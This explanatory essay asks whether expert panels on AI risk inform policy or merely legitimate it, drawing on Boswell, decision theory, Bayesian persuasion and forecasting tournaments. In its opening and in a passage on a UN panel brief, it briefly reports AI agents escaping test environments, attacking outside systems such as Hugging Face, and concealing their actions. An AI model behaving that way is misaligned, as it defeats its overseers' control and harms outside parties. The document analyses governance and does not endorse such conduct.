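# Do expert bodies on AI risk inform decisions or legitimate them?

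## What do expert bodies on AI risk do, and for whom?

An expert body is a standing or temporary group of specialists who assess evidence for decision-makers. Governments, the United Nations and companies have set up several to study the risks of artificial intelligence. Some risks come from people, who might use a model to build a weapon or break into a computer network. Others come from AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and may escape their developers' control. Members read the research, question companies and write reports or recommendations. They can rarely make rules, so they influence decisions through the officials and politicians who read or cite their work.

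In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom had to decide whether to put new restrictions on frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked outside websites, and public alarm was growing. On 18 September Newsom told two state agencies to recommend changes in the law by 16 November (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He wanted outside evaluation of models, independent checks on companies' safety plans, wider reporting of incidents, and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down in an emergency. Some of this had been in a bill he vetoed in 2024. Five days after giving the order, he announced four advisers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor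 Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*). The recommendations came out on 18 November. One of them would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

The four advisers could probably change little about the policy's direction. The kill switch was already in the headline when the governor announced their names, and in the same release Nelson praised the order for asking "exactly the right questions". But several questions were still open: who would verify a company's claims, what counts as an emergency, which incidents companies must report, and whether a shutdown order would work at all on a model with many running copies. Sound advice on any of these could lead to a better law.

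Apart from any effect on the content of the law, the advisers' reputations could also help Newsom explain why he changed his position. He had vetoed similar rules two years earlier, and Kuang describes him as a likely presidential contender. The summary of Johnson (2026), *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, credited the recommendations to "a panel of experts", though the order had made the agencies responsible for them and the experts only advised.

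Governments can also save time by going straight to the companies without convening experts first. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the same summer the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model's capabilities. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities.

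### Prediction and analysis

The epistemic function of an expert body is to improve what decision-makers know. It covers two kinds of work that call for different skills.

Prediction concerns what will happen, such as how capable models will be in three years or how likely it is that someone will use one to attack a power grid. Events eventually show whether a prediction was right. If a body attaches probabilities to many predictions, anyone can later check its calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events occurred.

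In analysis, experts assess what the existing evidence supports. They sort strong studies from weak ones, correct mistakes that have spread among officials or in the press, and show where specialists disagree and why. The quality of an analysis is harder to measure because no single later event proves it right. Analysis may still be the more useful of the two to an official who has read six conflicting reports.

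The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI deliberately kept analysis separate from prediction in its brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief discusses an incident that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The simplest reading was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel also raised a graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. A government persuaded only of the first reading would tighten network security and leave training alone. The panel declined to predict a severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will stay controllable.

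That restraint has a drawback. In its preliminary report of July 2026, described in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the same panel pointed out that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. This is often called the evidence dilemma. If experts report only what is already established, officials must still choose between acting without clear evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Experts who go further have to forecast, so their advice is only as good as their forecasts.

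### Boswell's three uses of expert knowledge

In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, the political scientist Christina Boswell (2008) argues that public bodies are just as likely to want expertise for other reasons as to learn something, and distinguishes three uses of it.

- **Instrumental use:** officials draw on research to improve what they do. This is the epistemic function seen from the user's side.
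- **Legitimizing use:** an organisation gains standing because others see it consulting experts, and so strengthens its claim to money or to authority over a policy area. What the experts found matters less. The more common term for this is the legitimating function.
- **Substantiating use:** officials who already hold a position cite expert work to support it against opponents.

Boswell's theory assumes that public agencies care most about legitimacy, meaning that they meet society's expectations about how they should be organised, talk and perform. An agency that is unsure of its survival, or of its ability to compete with rivals for resources, has more reason to turn to experts for any of the three purposes. Which purpose dominates depends on other conditions.

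Instrumental use is most likely in what the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson calls an action organisation, which others judge by its results. The organisation must also recognise that gaps in its knowledge are holding it back. Legitimizing use is more typical of a political organisation, which others judge by what it says and decides. The people around it must recognise the uncertainty and respect expertise, or consulting experts would not improve its standing with them. Substantiating use can occur in both kinds. It requires a dispute whose parties accept evidence as a proper way to settle it. Where they think popular support should decide, as they tend to in disputes over values, citing research rarely wins the argument. Boswell also gives observable indicators for each use, such as how eagerly an organisation publicises its research.

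Boswell's example was the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002 with the stated purpose of supplying data for better immigration policy. The Commission first wanted a network of independent, well-reputed researchers, but national interior ministries preferred to send their own officials and largely got their way. Few staff in the responsible directorate knew of the network's studies, apart from the handful who ran it. Some senior officials valued the network anyway, partly because studying a blocked topic, such as migrant workers in health care, might get governments used to discussing it. People in the same organisation thus wanted different things from the same experts, and what they wanted changed over the years.

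The evidence for this is modest: nine interviews, a questionnaire that ten officials filled in, three observed meetings and a set of documents. Boswell also acknowledges picking a case in which the symbolic uses were especially likely, so the study shows that they occur but not how common they are. Boswell calls the closing remark that they probably pervade most administrative departments a "surmise". A later book, Boswell (2009), developed the argument across European immigration policies.

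AI risk appears to meet nearly all of these conditions. Everybody involved admits to large gaps in knowledge. The policy is in dispute, and much of the dispute is over facts that evidence could in principle settle, such as whether a model can evade a shutdown. Politicians can rarely show that they prevented a catastrophe, so voters judge them by what they say and decide. If Boswell's theory is right, legitimizing and substantiating uses of expert knowledge should be common in AI policy. An enforcement agency with cases to win has more reason to want the knowledge itself.

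### Legitimacy, perceived and deserved

Boswell treats legitimacy as something an audience grants. This perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a body has the right to be heeded. Political philosophers have mostly worried about a separate question, whether the body deserves to be heeded.

Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, policy-making and democracy*, start from the claim that modern democracies cannot function well without experts. They sort the objections to giving experts power into two groups. Some concern knowledge: experts disagree, get locked into the outlook of their own discipline, or adjust their advice to suit politicians. Others concern democracy. An epidemiologist knows more than most people about how a virus spreads, but has no special authority on how to weigh deaths against lost schooling or civil liberties, which in a democracy is for citizens and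 their representatives to decide. By the same reasoning, AI experts have a strong claim to be heard on what a model can do, but a much weaker one on how much risk a society should accept in return for the benefits.

An expert body can have one of the two kinds of legitimacy without the other because outsiders can seldom check the experts' reasoning. As Christensen and colleagues point out, most people have to go by signs such as a post at a respected institute or articles in peer-reviewed journals. A government can cite the same signs in a press release. People may therefore trust a panel with impressive members before it has done any work, and never come to trust a careful panel whose members are unknown.

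A third distinction comes from research on environmental science. David Cash and colleagues (2003) argued that an assessment is likely to influence decisions only if its audience finds it credible, salient and legitimate. Credibility is how technically sound the audience believes the findings are. Salience is how relevant the assessment is to the decision, including whether it arrives in time. Legitimacy here means that people see the process as unbiased and as fair to those with different values and interests. This is a narrower form of perceived legitimacy than Boswell's.

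These qualities can conflict. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that heavy government involvement can damage a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can leave its findings irrelevant to them. Speed can also conflict with thorough review. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, has time for extensive review because each cycle of reports takes six to seven years. An AI report on that schedule would describe models no longer in use.

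### The main bodies

The bodies now at work on AI differ in who picks the members and in what the members may say.

| Body | Who appoints | Who writes | What they may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government chose the chair; some 30 countries and several international organisations nominate an advisory panel | About 100 independent experts under the chair | The state of the evidence on general-purpose AI; no policy recommendations |
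| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The 40 members | Yearly assessments and shorter briefs on non-military AI; relevant to policy, but prescribing none |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The panel's independent experts | Advice on enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI; alerts about systemic risks |
| National and state groups, such as California's in 2026 | The government that wants the advice | Varies; in California state agencies, with the experts advising | Often recommendations for new law |

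Two of these bodies focus on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so.

The UN panel has the most elaborate claim to represent the world. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. Selection took account of expertise, region and gender, and no country may have more than two members. The panel's findings need no UN review or approval. The panel may not prescribe policy, but this rule is hard to keep in practice. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel's second brief, in November 2026, advised that a country's choice of technology should follow from its problems, resources and priorities, and presented smaller or openly available models as an alternative to frontier ones. This advice is sensible, but it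 is close to a policy recommendation.

The EU panel works closer to decisions. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026. By late November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they had contributed questions to the formal requests for information that the EU's AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models escaping containment. This looks like instrumental use in Boswell's sense, because an enforcer needed to know what to ask. However, the account comes from the Commission, which has an interest in showing that it listens to scientists.

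### "An IPCC for AI"

Plans for an AI panel modelled on the climate panel, the IPCC, predate today's chatbots. In June 2018 Canada and France announced that they would collaborate on AI, and a background note from the Prime Minister of Canada proposed an International Panel on AI as a global reference point for research results and best practice. Simonite (2020) reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* that the United States disliked the plan. Little more than a year after the announcement, the project had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI.

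The idea came back in 2023, after language models had become famous. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a global panel of scientists, technology firms and independent experts modelled on the IPCC, citing a recent warning from AI developers and academics about the risk of extinction (ANSA, 2023). A month later Mustafa Suleyman (2023) and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt complained in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what they were about to regulate. They wanted an independent body that would report on the state of AI and make "evidence-based predictions about what's coming".

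The fuller plan appeared on 27 October 2023, days before the first global AI safety summit, in Britain. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) had seven signatories, including Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The panel would regularly evaluate AI's capabilities and risks and estimate when technical milestones would arrive. It would cover only safety and security, hold no regulatory power, have its own stable funding, and protect companies' intellectual property so that they would share detailed information. The signatories wanted the panel to serve both functions, by providing better knowledge and by being a body that governments and firms around the world would trust.

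Three of the seven had built or run leading AI companies, and a plan that puts fact-finding before rules suits such companies. The plan could still be right, because lawmakers in 2023 knew little about the technology and the firms held much of the evidence.

Suleyman and Schmidt's proposed AI panel would be less like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) than the comparison suggests. They wanted computer scientists in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats", whereas governments help set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. The proposal thus borrowed the IPCC's reputation but left out government involvement, which may be one reason governments accept the IPCC's results. The IPCC can also draw on a huge published literature. Robert Trager (2024), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warned that a similar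 commission on frontier AI would face serious difficulty because so little scientific research on advanced AI existed.

Nobody built the panel as proposed. The British summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which kept the narrow focus on risk. The UN panel, which followed from a General Assembly resolution of August 2025, also covers the opportunities and social effects of AI. Negotiators disagreed over how much say governments should have. According to Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a light channel for government guidance and a bigger part in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution left the panel's rules of procedure vague. When the panel's forty experts took their seats in 2026, four had their main jobs at large American technology companies.

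## How can informing a decision be told apart from justifying it?

How a government uses a panel's advice is much harder to observe than where the panel's members work. Suppose a ministry asks a panel whether a new AI system is safe, the panel answers yes, and the ministry approves the system and cites the panel. The public record would look the same whether the official in charge was undecided until the report arrived or had decided months earlier and wanted the report to justify the decision.

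Researchers can try to tell whether experts' work informs a decision or justifies it by watching how the organisation treats that work, from choosing the topic to publishing the findings. They can also ask what the organisation would have done if the experts had reported something different.

### How an organisation treats its research

Boswell distinguishes instrumental, legitimizing and substantiating uses of expertise. She suggests telling them apart by how closely the research fits the organisation's own tasks, how much decision-makers care about its content, and how eager the organisation is to publicise it.

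An agency that wants to learn will commission research where it is ready to change what it does, and will make sure the findings reach the staff who need them. It has no special reason to care whether outsiders notice. An agency that wants to raise its standing will organise its research the way its peers expect, leave the topics and findings to a research unit, and publicise the work widely. An agency that wants support for its side of a dispute will choose topics that match the points in dispute. Its senior officials will want to know the conclusions but not the methods, and they will publicise whichever studies help their case.

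The European Commission often treated the European Migration Network, the case Boswell examined, in ways that did not fit the network's stated purpose of improving policy. The network published a study of reception systems for asylum seekers in May 2006, when the directive on that subject was already in force. It scheduled another, on voluntary return, to finish several months after ministers needed it. One official told Boswell about relying on research institutes and conferences instead. Meanwhile, the Commission paid for "nice shiny looking brochures" and sent them to governments, campaign groups and members of the European Parliament ahead of the 2007 negotiations over the network's legal basis.

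Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. The studies may have been late because of bad planning, since the network's first project was far too ambitious and many national contributors missed the deadline. The Commission timed some later studies to come out before its own proposals. Publicity is an especially weak sign for AI bodies, because a panel meant to inform every UN member government cannot do so quietly. The European Commission's AI panel also gives mixed signs, since the Commission publicised the panel members' help with enforcement. Boswell concedes that the theory is difficult to test rigorously, partly because the conditions that favour each use overlap.

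The indicators also concern what an organisation wants from its experts, which may differ from what it gets. An agency may hire a panel for show and then learn something that changes its mind, or read the advice with interest and decide as it would have anyway. To find out whether advice improved a decision, one has to compare the decision with what the organisation would have decided without the advice.

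### The value of information

Decision theorists have a measure for this comparison. The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, because advice was available before it was made. *The Value of Information in War* credits the theory to Ronald Howard of Stanford, in 1966. In symbols:

Value of information = Σ P(f) × max E[u(a) | f] − max E[u(a)]

Here f is a finding the experts might report, P(f) is the probability that they report it, a is an action open to the decision-maker, and E[u(a)] is how good the result of that action is on average. The part before the minus sign is the average result, over all possible findings, when the decision-maker picks the best action after learning the finding. The part after it is the average result when the decision-maker picks the best action on existing knowledge alone.

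In a textbook example, there is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella costs $50 on average. If an umbrella costs $20, it makes sense for someone without a forecast to buy one. A perfect forecast would let them spend the $20 only on the one day in ten when it rains, an average of $2, so the forecast is worth $18.

A weaker forecaster might be able to tell only whether the chance of rain is 5% or 15%. These forecasts contain real information and may be perfectly calibrated. But the expected damage is $25 on the drier days and $75 on the wetter ones. Both exceed the umbrella's $20 price, so a sensible person buys it regardless, and the forecast is worth nothing for this decision.

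One way to tell whether an expert body informed a decision is to ask whether a different finding would have changed it. California's advisers in 2026 might have concluded that a shutdown order could never reach every running copy of a model. If the governor would have backed the kill switch whatever they found, their advice on this point had no value for his decision, however sound it was, though it could still have helped him defend the decision.

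Advice informs a decision if different findings would have changed it. An official who approves a system after a favourable report, but would have refused it after an unfavourable one, has used the advice, even if the official was leaning towards approval all along. Counting how often experts change a government's mind therefore understates the value of their advice.

A visible change of plan is still useful evidence that expert advice informed a decision. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test AI models before release, found safety problems that developers then fixed. Had the testers found nothing, the developers would presumably have released those models without the fixes. Such cases are weaker evidence of how a developer would react to a problem with no quick fix, where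 the only useful response is to delay or cancel the release.

### A panel designed by an interested party

A finding can change decisions and still leave the people who rely on it no better off. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full outcome. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

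The same numbers apply to a panel that checks AI systems. Suppose a system has a 0.3 chance of being safe. The public gains 1 if it accepts a safe system, loses 1 if it accepts an unsafe one, and gets 0 if it refuses. A sponsor, which could be a developer or a government, wants the public to accept as many systems as possible. The sponsor designs the panel, and the public knows the design.

Without a panel, accepting a system is worth 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 on average. Refusing is worth 0, so the public refuses everything. The panel therefore has value only if it raises the public's average payoff above 0.

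Suppose every panel clears all the safe systems and a share e of the unsafe ones, by mistake or by design. It then clears 0.3 + 0.7e of all systems. The chance that a cleared system is safe is 0.3 divided by that total, and the public accepts if this chance is at least one half. When it accepts, it gains 0.3 from the safe systems and loses 0.7e from the unsafe ones.

| Unsafe systems cleared (e) | Share of all systems cleared | Chance that a cleared system is safe | Public's response to clearance | Value to the public |
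|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 + 0 = 30% | 0.30 / 0.30 = 100% | Accepts | 0.30 − 0 = 0.30 |
| One in seven | 0.30 + 0.10 = 40% | 0.30 / 0.40 = 75% | Accepts | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Three in seven | 0.30 + 0.30 = 60% | 0.30 / 0.60 = 50% | Indifferent, so accepts | 0.30 − 0.30 = 0 |
| All | 0.30 + 0.70 = 100% | 0.30 / 1.00 = 30% | Ignores it and refuses | 0 |

Suppose that 30 of a hundred systems are safe and 70 are unsafe. A panel that lets through one unsafe system in seven clears the 30 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones. The public accepts all 40, gaining 30 from the safe systems and losing 10 from the unsafe ones. The net gain is 20, or 0.20 for each of the hundred systems.

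When the panel clears three in seven unsafe systems, the public accepts twice as many systems as it would with a perfect panel, but its benefit falls from 0.30 to zero because the harm from the unsafe systems exactly cancels the gain from the safe ones. (A cleared system is then exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the public has no reason to prefer either answer, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that it does what the sponsor wants. If the panel cleared slightly fewer unsafe systems, the public would have a small reason to accept.) The public's decisions still depend on the panel's findings, since it accepts every system the panel clears and refuses the other 40%. Researchers who recorded only whether officials followed the panel would therefore judge it a success.

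A sponsor who cares only about public acceptance wants a panel exactly as lax as the public will tolerate. If the panel approves everything, its approval contains no information, and the public goes back to refusing.

Such a panel never blocks a safe system, because the sponsor would lose an acceptance and gain nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that, under the sponsor's best design, the audience can be certain it is right whenever it takes the action the sponsor likes least. A panel can therefore be right every time it refuses a system and still be badly biased, because all its errors are among the systems it clears.

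In the model, sponsors also have a reason to set up panels on controversial matters in particular. If the public would accept a system anyway, a sponsor can only lose by having it examined. The sponsor gains when the public would otherwise reject the system but is unsure enough that a favorable finding would change its mind.

### When the public cannot see the error rate

In the example, the public knows how often the panel clears unsafe systems. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where this is roughly realistic. For example, major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone, and drug companies submit a trial's design to the regulator beforehand. Outsiders can usually find out who sits on an AI panel and what its mandate is, but they can't work out from this how often the panel would clear an unsafe system.

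If the error rate is hidden, a sponsor has an incentive to promise a strict panel and run a lax one. A public that understands this will distrust any clearance, including one from an honest panel. It then refuses all systems and loses the 0.30 that a perfect panel could have given it.

The public can do even worse if people believe the panel is perfect and accept every system it clears. The value to them is still 0.3 − 0.7e, which can fall below zero. If the panel clears five in seven unsafe systems, they accept 80% of all systems and lose 0.20 on average. If it clears everything, they lose 0.40 on average and would have been better off with no panel.

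*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers cases between these extremes. Its example is a central bank that usually issues its own report on the economy but sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader chooses. A firm deciding how much to invest cannot tell which kind of report it is reading.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the panel is independent and makes no mistakes, and a 20% chance that the sponsor controls it and makes it clear everything. Unsafe systems then get through 20% of the time. The panel clears 44% of all systems (30% that are safe and 14% that are unsafe), and its value to the public is 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16. People should keep accepting its clearances as long as they think the chance that it is independent is at least four in seven, or about 57%. Below that, they are no longer persuaded by a clearance, even an honest one.

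Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating with a rational audience would serve the sponsor better than an openly designed investigation, so the 60% in the example is the most the sponsor can achieve with such an audience. A sponsor can exceed it only if people overrate the panel, which famous members may lead them to do when they cannot check its reasoning.

### Approval from a body that can refuse

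A sponsor can also seek approval from a body it does not control. In *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), the political scientist Alexander Thompson asked why powerful states go to the UN Security Council before using force when they could win without its help. He argues that the Council's members have diverse interests and might well refuse, so other countries can learn something from its approval that they could not learn from the approval of like-minded states, which would have agreed anyway.

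On this account, the approval informs two audiences. Foreign governments, which worry about a powerful state's intentions, learn that it was willing to accept the delay, bargaining, scrutiny and limits on its actions that come with going to the Council. A state with aggressive aims would be less willing to accept these. Foreign publics have little time to study a distant conflict, so they use the Council's vote as a shortcut for judging whether the action is justified.

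In the panel example, how persuasive an approval is depends on how much more likely the panel is to clear a safe system than an unsafe one. The panel that clears all safe systems and one in seven unsafe systems is seven times as likely to clear a safe one. Strictness alone does not make approval more persuasive. If a panel rejects half of all systems at random, a system it clears still has only a 30% chance of being safe. A body can also be so strict that its approval is highly persuasive but its advice is less useful than it could be. A panel that rejects every unsafe system and half of the safe ones gives completely convincing approval, but it clears only 15% of systems and is worth 0.15, half as much as a perfect panel.

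Thompson's main case is the Gulf War of 1990–91, in which the United States sought Security Council resolutions at every stage. About 70% of Western Europeans supported that intervention. In January 2003, only 19% of Europeans supported the coming war in Iraq, which the Council never authorised. The two wars differed in other ways, since the first was a response to the invasion of Kuwait, so polls about the 2003 war alone make a better comparison. In most European Union countries, the prospect of UN authorisation raised support for that war by 30 to 50 percent.

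But people may have responded to the Council's authority without learning anything from its vote. Thompson accepts that both explanations predict the same broad result, and looks for finer differences. The Council is neither transparent nor democratic, and its members share few values, yet its approval counts for more than NATO's, whose members share many. In France, 75% of people approved of using force in 1990, but only 42% wanted French troops to take part. People moved by a sense of duty should have wanted to help. And in 325 pages of Council debates, speakers called the Council or its resolutions legitimate only once, though critics also denied that they were.

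This evidence is suggestive at best, because people can think a war is rightful and still want other countries to do the fighting. Also, diplomats who avoided the word "legitimate" constantly spoke of the will of the international community, which sounds very much like a claim to legitimacy.

The argument still qualifies Boswell's theory. Boswell (2009), in *The symbolic functions of knowledge*, calls the legitimizing and substantiating uses symbolic because the organisation values knowledge as a signal and not for its content. If Thompson is right, the signal keeps working only while the audience believes the content could have been different. A company that wants people to trust its new model would gain more from a known critic's approval than from that of a friendly panel, but it would also risk the critic's refusal.

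### Can the two functions be separated at all?

The value of information and the panel example both assume that one can state what experts found without mentioning what anyone wanted. Many scholars of science and technology doubt this. In *States of Knowledge*, Sheila Jasanoff (2004) argues that societies produce scientific knowledge and social order together, which she calls co-production. On this view, how people describe the world depends on their institutions and values, and the institutions in turn depend on those descriptions.

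Jasanoff used the IPCC as an example in a 2014 Future Earth interview, *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’*, saying that governments created it to make climate a single global concern and that its discussions treated carbon as equally dangerous wherever it came from. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, writing in New Delhi, objected that this ignored the difference between "subsistence" emissions, such as those from a poor farmer's rice paddy, and "luxury" emissions, such as those from a rich household's third car. Treating all carbon equally is correct as physics, but as a basis for policy it favours some solutions, such as a global carbon market, over others. Checking the IPCC's temperature forecasts against measured temperatures would not reveal that choice.

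The word "safe" in the panel example involves a similar choice. Before anyone can measure a panel's error rate, someone has to decide whether only catastrophes make a system unsafe, or whether fraud and lost jobs do too. The payoffs also involve a choice. Suppose the public loses 9 from an unsafe system, where before it lost 1, and the panel again clears one unsafe system in seven. Out of a hundred systems, accepting the 40 it clears would bring a gain of 30 and a loss of 90, so the public should refuse them all. The panel's value to the public falls from 0.20 to zero, though its findings are the same.

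Jasanoff argues in *Expertise and Regulatory Science* that the advisory process itself produces the line between science and policy. Drawing that line can benefit those involved. In an earlier article, Jasanoff wrote that regulators need a plausible scientific rationale for their decisions, so officials, scientists and interest groups compete over who may interpret the science. *Credibility in Policy Expertise*, an analysis of 12 policy research settings, likewise found that experts used distinctions between research and policy to gain credibility.

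Informing a decision and justifying it can be closely tied in practice, because keeping an expert body's meetings confidential can serve both functions. *Democratisation of scientific advice* (Bal, Bijker and Hendriks, 2004) followed ten reports by the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the government on the state of medical knowledge, and drew on about 80 interviews. The council publishes its reports and the names of its committee members but keeps their meetings confidential. A council secretary explained that this keeps lobbyists away and lets members speak frankly, which should improve the advice. Bal and colleagues add that the council must "speak with one voice" to remain credible, and that revealing its temporary disagreements would make this harder. The council paid for the research, which may have made it easier to conclude that its practices were sound.

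The same three researchers, Bijker, Bal and Hendriks, ask in their book on the council, *The paradox of scientific authority*, how scientific advice can be influential even when the standing of science is low. In *Preserving a Space for Science in an Age of Democracy*, a review of the book, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) explains the other half of the paradox, which is that governments turn to advisory committees when the science is least certain. They don't need a committee to recommend insulating high-voltage wires. A committee on an uncertain subject cannot base its authority on settled facts alone, so more of its authority depends on how it works and whom it includes. By choosing whom to consult, the Health Council also helps decide what counts as science on the subject. AI panels are in much the same position, because governments set them up when there was little evidence.

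These arguments show that values enter expert advice and that one practice can both inform a decision and justify it, but not that informing and justifying are the same. A researcher could compare open and closed committees to see which makes fewer mistakes, and separately ask the public which it trusts more. Confidential meetings might, for example, reduce mistakes but also reduce trust.

Jasanoff describes co-production as a way of interpreting events rather than a theory with predictive power, and says it "begs for illustration rather than proof". She also rejects the idea that science merely reflects political interests. It would be a misuse of her work to conclude that a careless panel is as good as a careful one.

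The Dutch researchers themselves separate technical questions from questions of value, at least partly. Collins reports that they sort problems by how much is unknown and how far the answer depends on values. Simple problems, where the evidence is available in principle, need only technical experts. Complex problems need experts from other fields. When existing methods cannot resolve the uncertainty, as with the effects of nanoparticles on health, the people affected should help decide how much risk is acceptable. When the dispute is about values, as it may be over technology to enhance the brain, the public should take part from the beginning. Whether a model can copy itself out of a test environment is close to what they call a simple problem.

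The case for judging advice by its outcomes is strong when the problem is relatively simple. People can check whether a security flaw reported by a tester exists, or whether a forecast came true. These checks are useful because a panel's prestige doesn't affect the result.

When disasters are rare, outcomes take longer to show whether a panel's approvals are reliable. Suppose the panel that clears three in seven unsafe systems has approved ten systems, about five of them unsafe, and each unsafe system has a 2% chance per year of causing a visible catastrophe. The chance that the first year passes without a catastrophe is about 90%, and the panel's record would then look the same as a perfect panel's. Refusals are even harder to check, because nobody finds out what a system would have done if the public had accepted it.

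People who judge expert bodies by outcomes also have to account for trust. A perfect panel is worth 0.30 to a public that believes it but nothing to one that doesn't, because that public refuses every system regardless of the advice. Perceived legitimacy therefore partly determines how much good the advice does, and a body that ignores how it looks may waste accurate findings.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* that advisers have to make value judgements to be useful, but in doing so lose the neutrality on which their authority rests. Pamuk thinks no committee can solve this alone, and wants governments to organise committees so that the public can scrutinise them. For the AI panel, that could mean publishing its definition of "safe" and its best estimate of its error rate. People who lose 1 from an unsafe system could then accept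 the systems the panel clears, and people who lose 9 could refuse them, without either group having to dispute the panel's findings.

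## How well do experts predict AI progress and harm?

Experts who give probabilities for their forecasts can measure their accuracy once enough of the outcomes are known. Since 2022, researchers have collected many such forecasts about AI, covering test scores, company revenue and government action. They have also asked experts for the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, or all of it. Officials may see both kinds of forecast from the same experts in one report, but only the forecasts about test scores, revenue and government action have a track record.

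### Scoring a forecast

Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance, about ten of them should happen. But someone who always forecasts the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without being useful.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question it is

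(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe the probability is q but report p, they should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. Their report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q.

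In July 2025, an AI system first reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists in 2022 gave this outcome a probability of 8.6%, while superforecasters, who have an unusually accurate record on shorter-term questions, gave it 2.3%.

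| Forecast | Score, given that AI won gold | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 | 0.086² = 0.007 |
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | 0.023² = 0.001 |
| Someone who says 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Both groups did far worse than someone with no opinion would have. This result alone doesn't make them bad forecasters, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Concluding that they forecast badly would require similar errors on other questions.

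### The 2022 tournament

These forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute wanted to compare two groups with different claims to know about humanity's future, so it recruited 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters. The participants debated in stages, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

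The median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The specialists' forecasts on the AI questions were closer than the superforecasters'. The institute calculated the average probability that each group had given to the results AI systems actually achieved on the Olympiad and three standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The average was 24.6% for the specialists and 9.7% for the superforecasters. Both groups had expected slower progress on all four.

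The specialists' better forecasts of AI progress are weak evidence that they are also nearer the truth about extinction. On the green technology questions, both groups expected too much progress, and the specialists were further off. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Specialists may simply expect technology in their own field to advance quickly, which would explain why their forecasts were better in AI and worse in climate technology.

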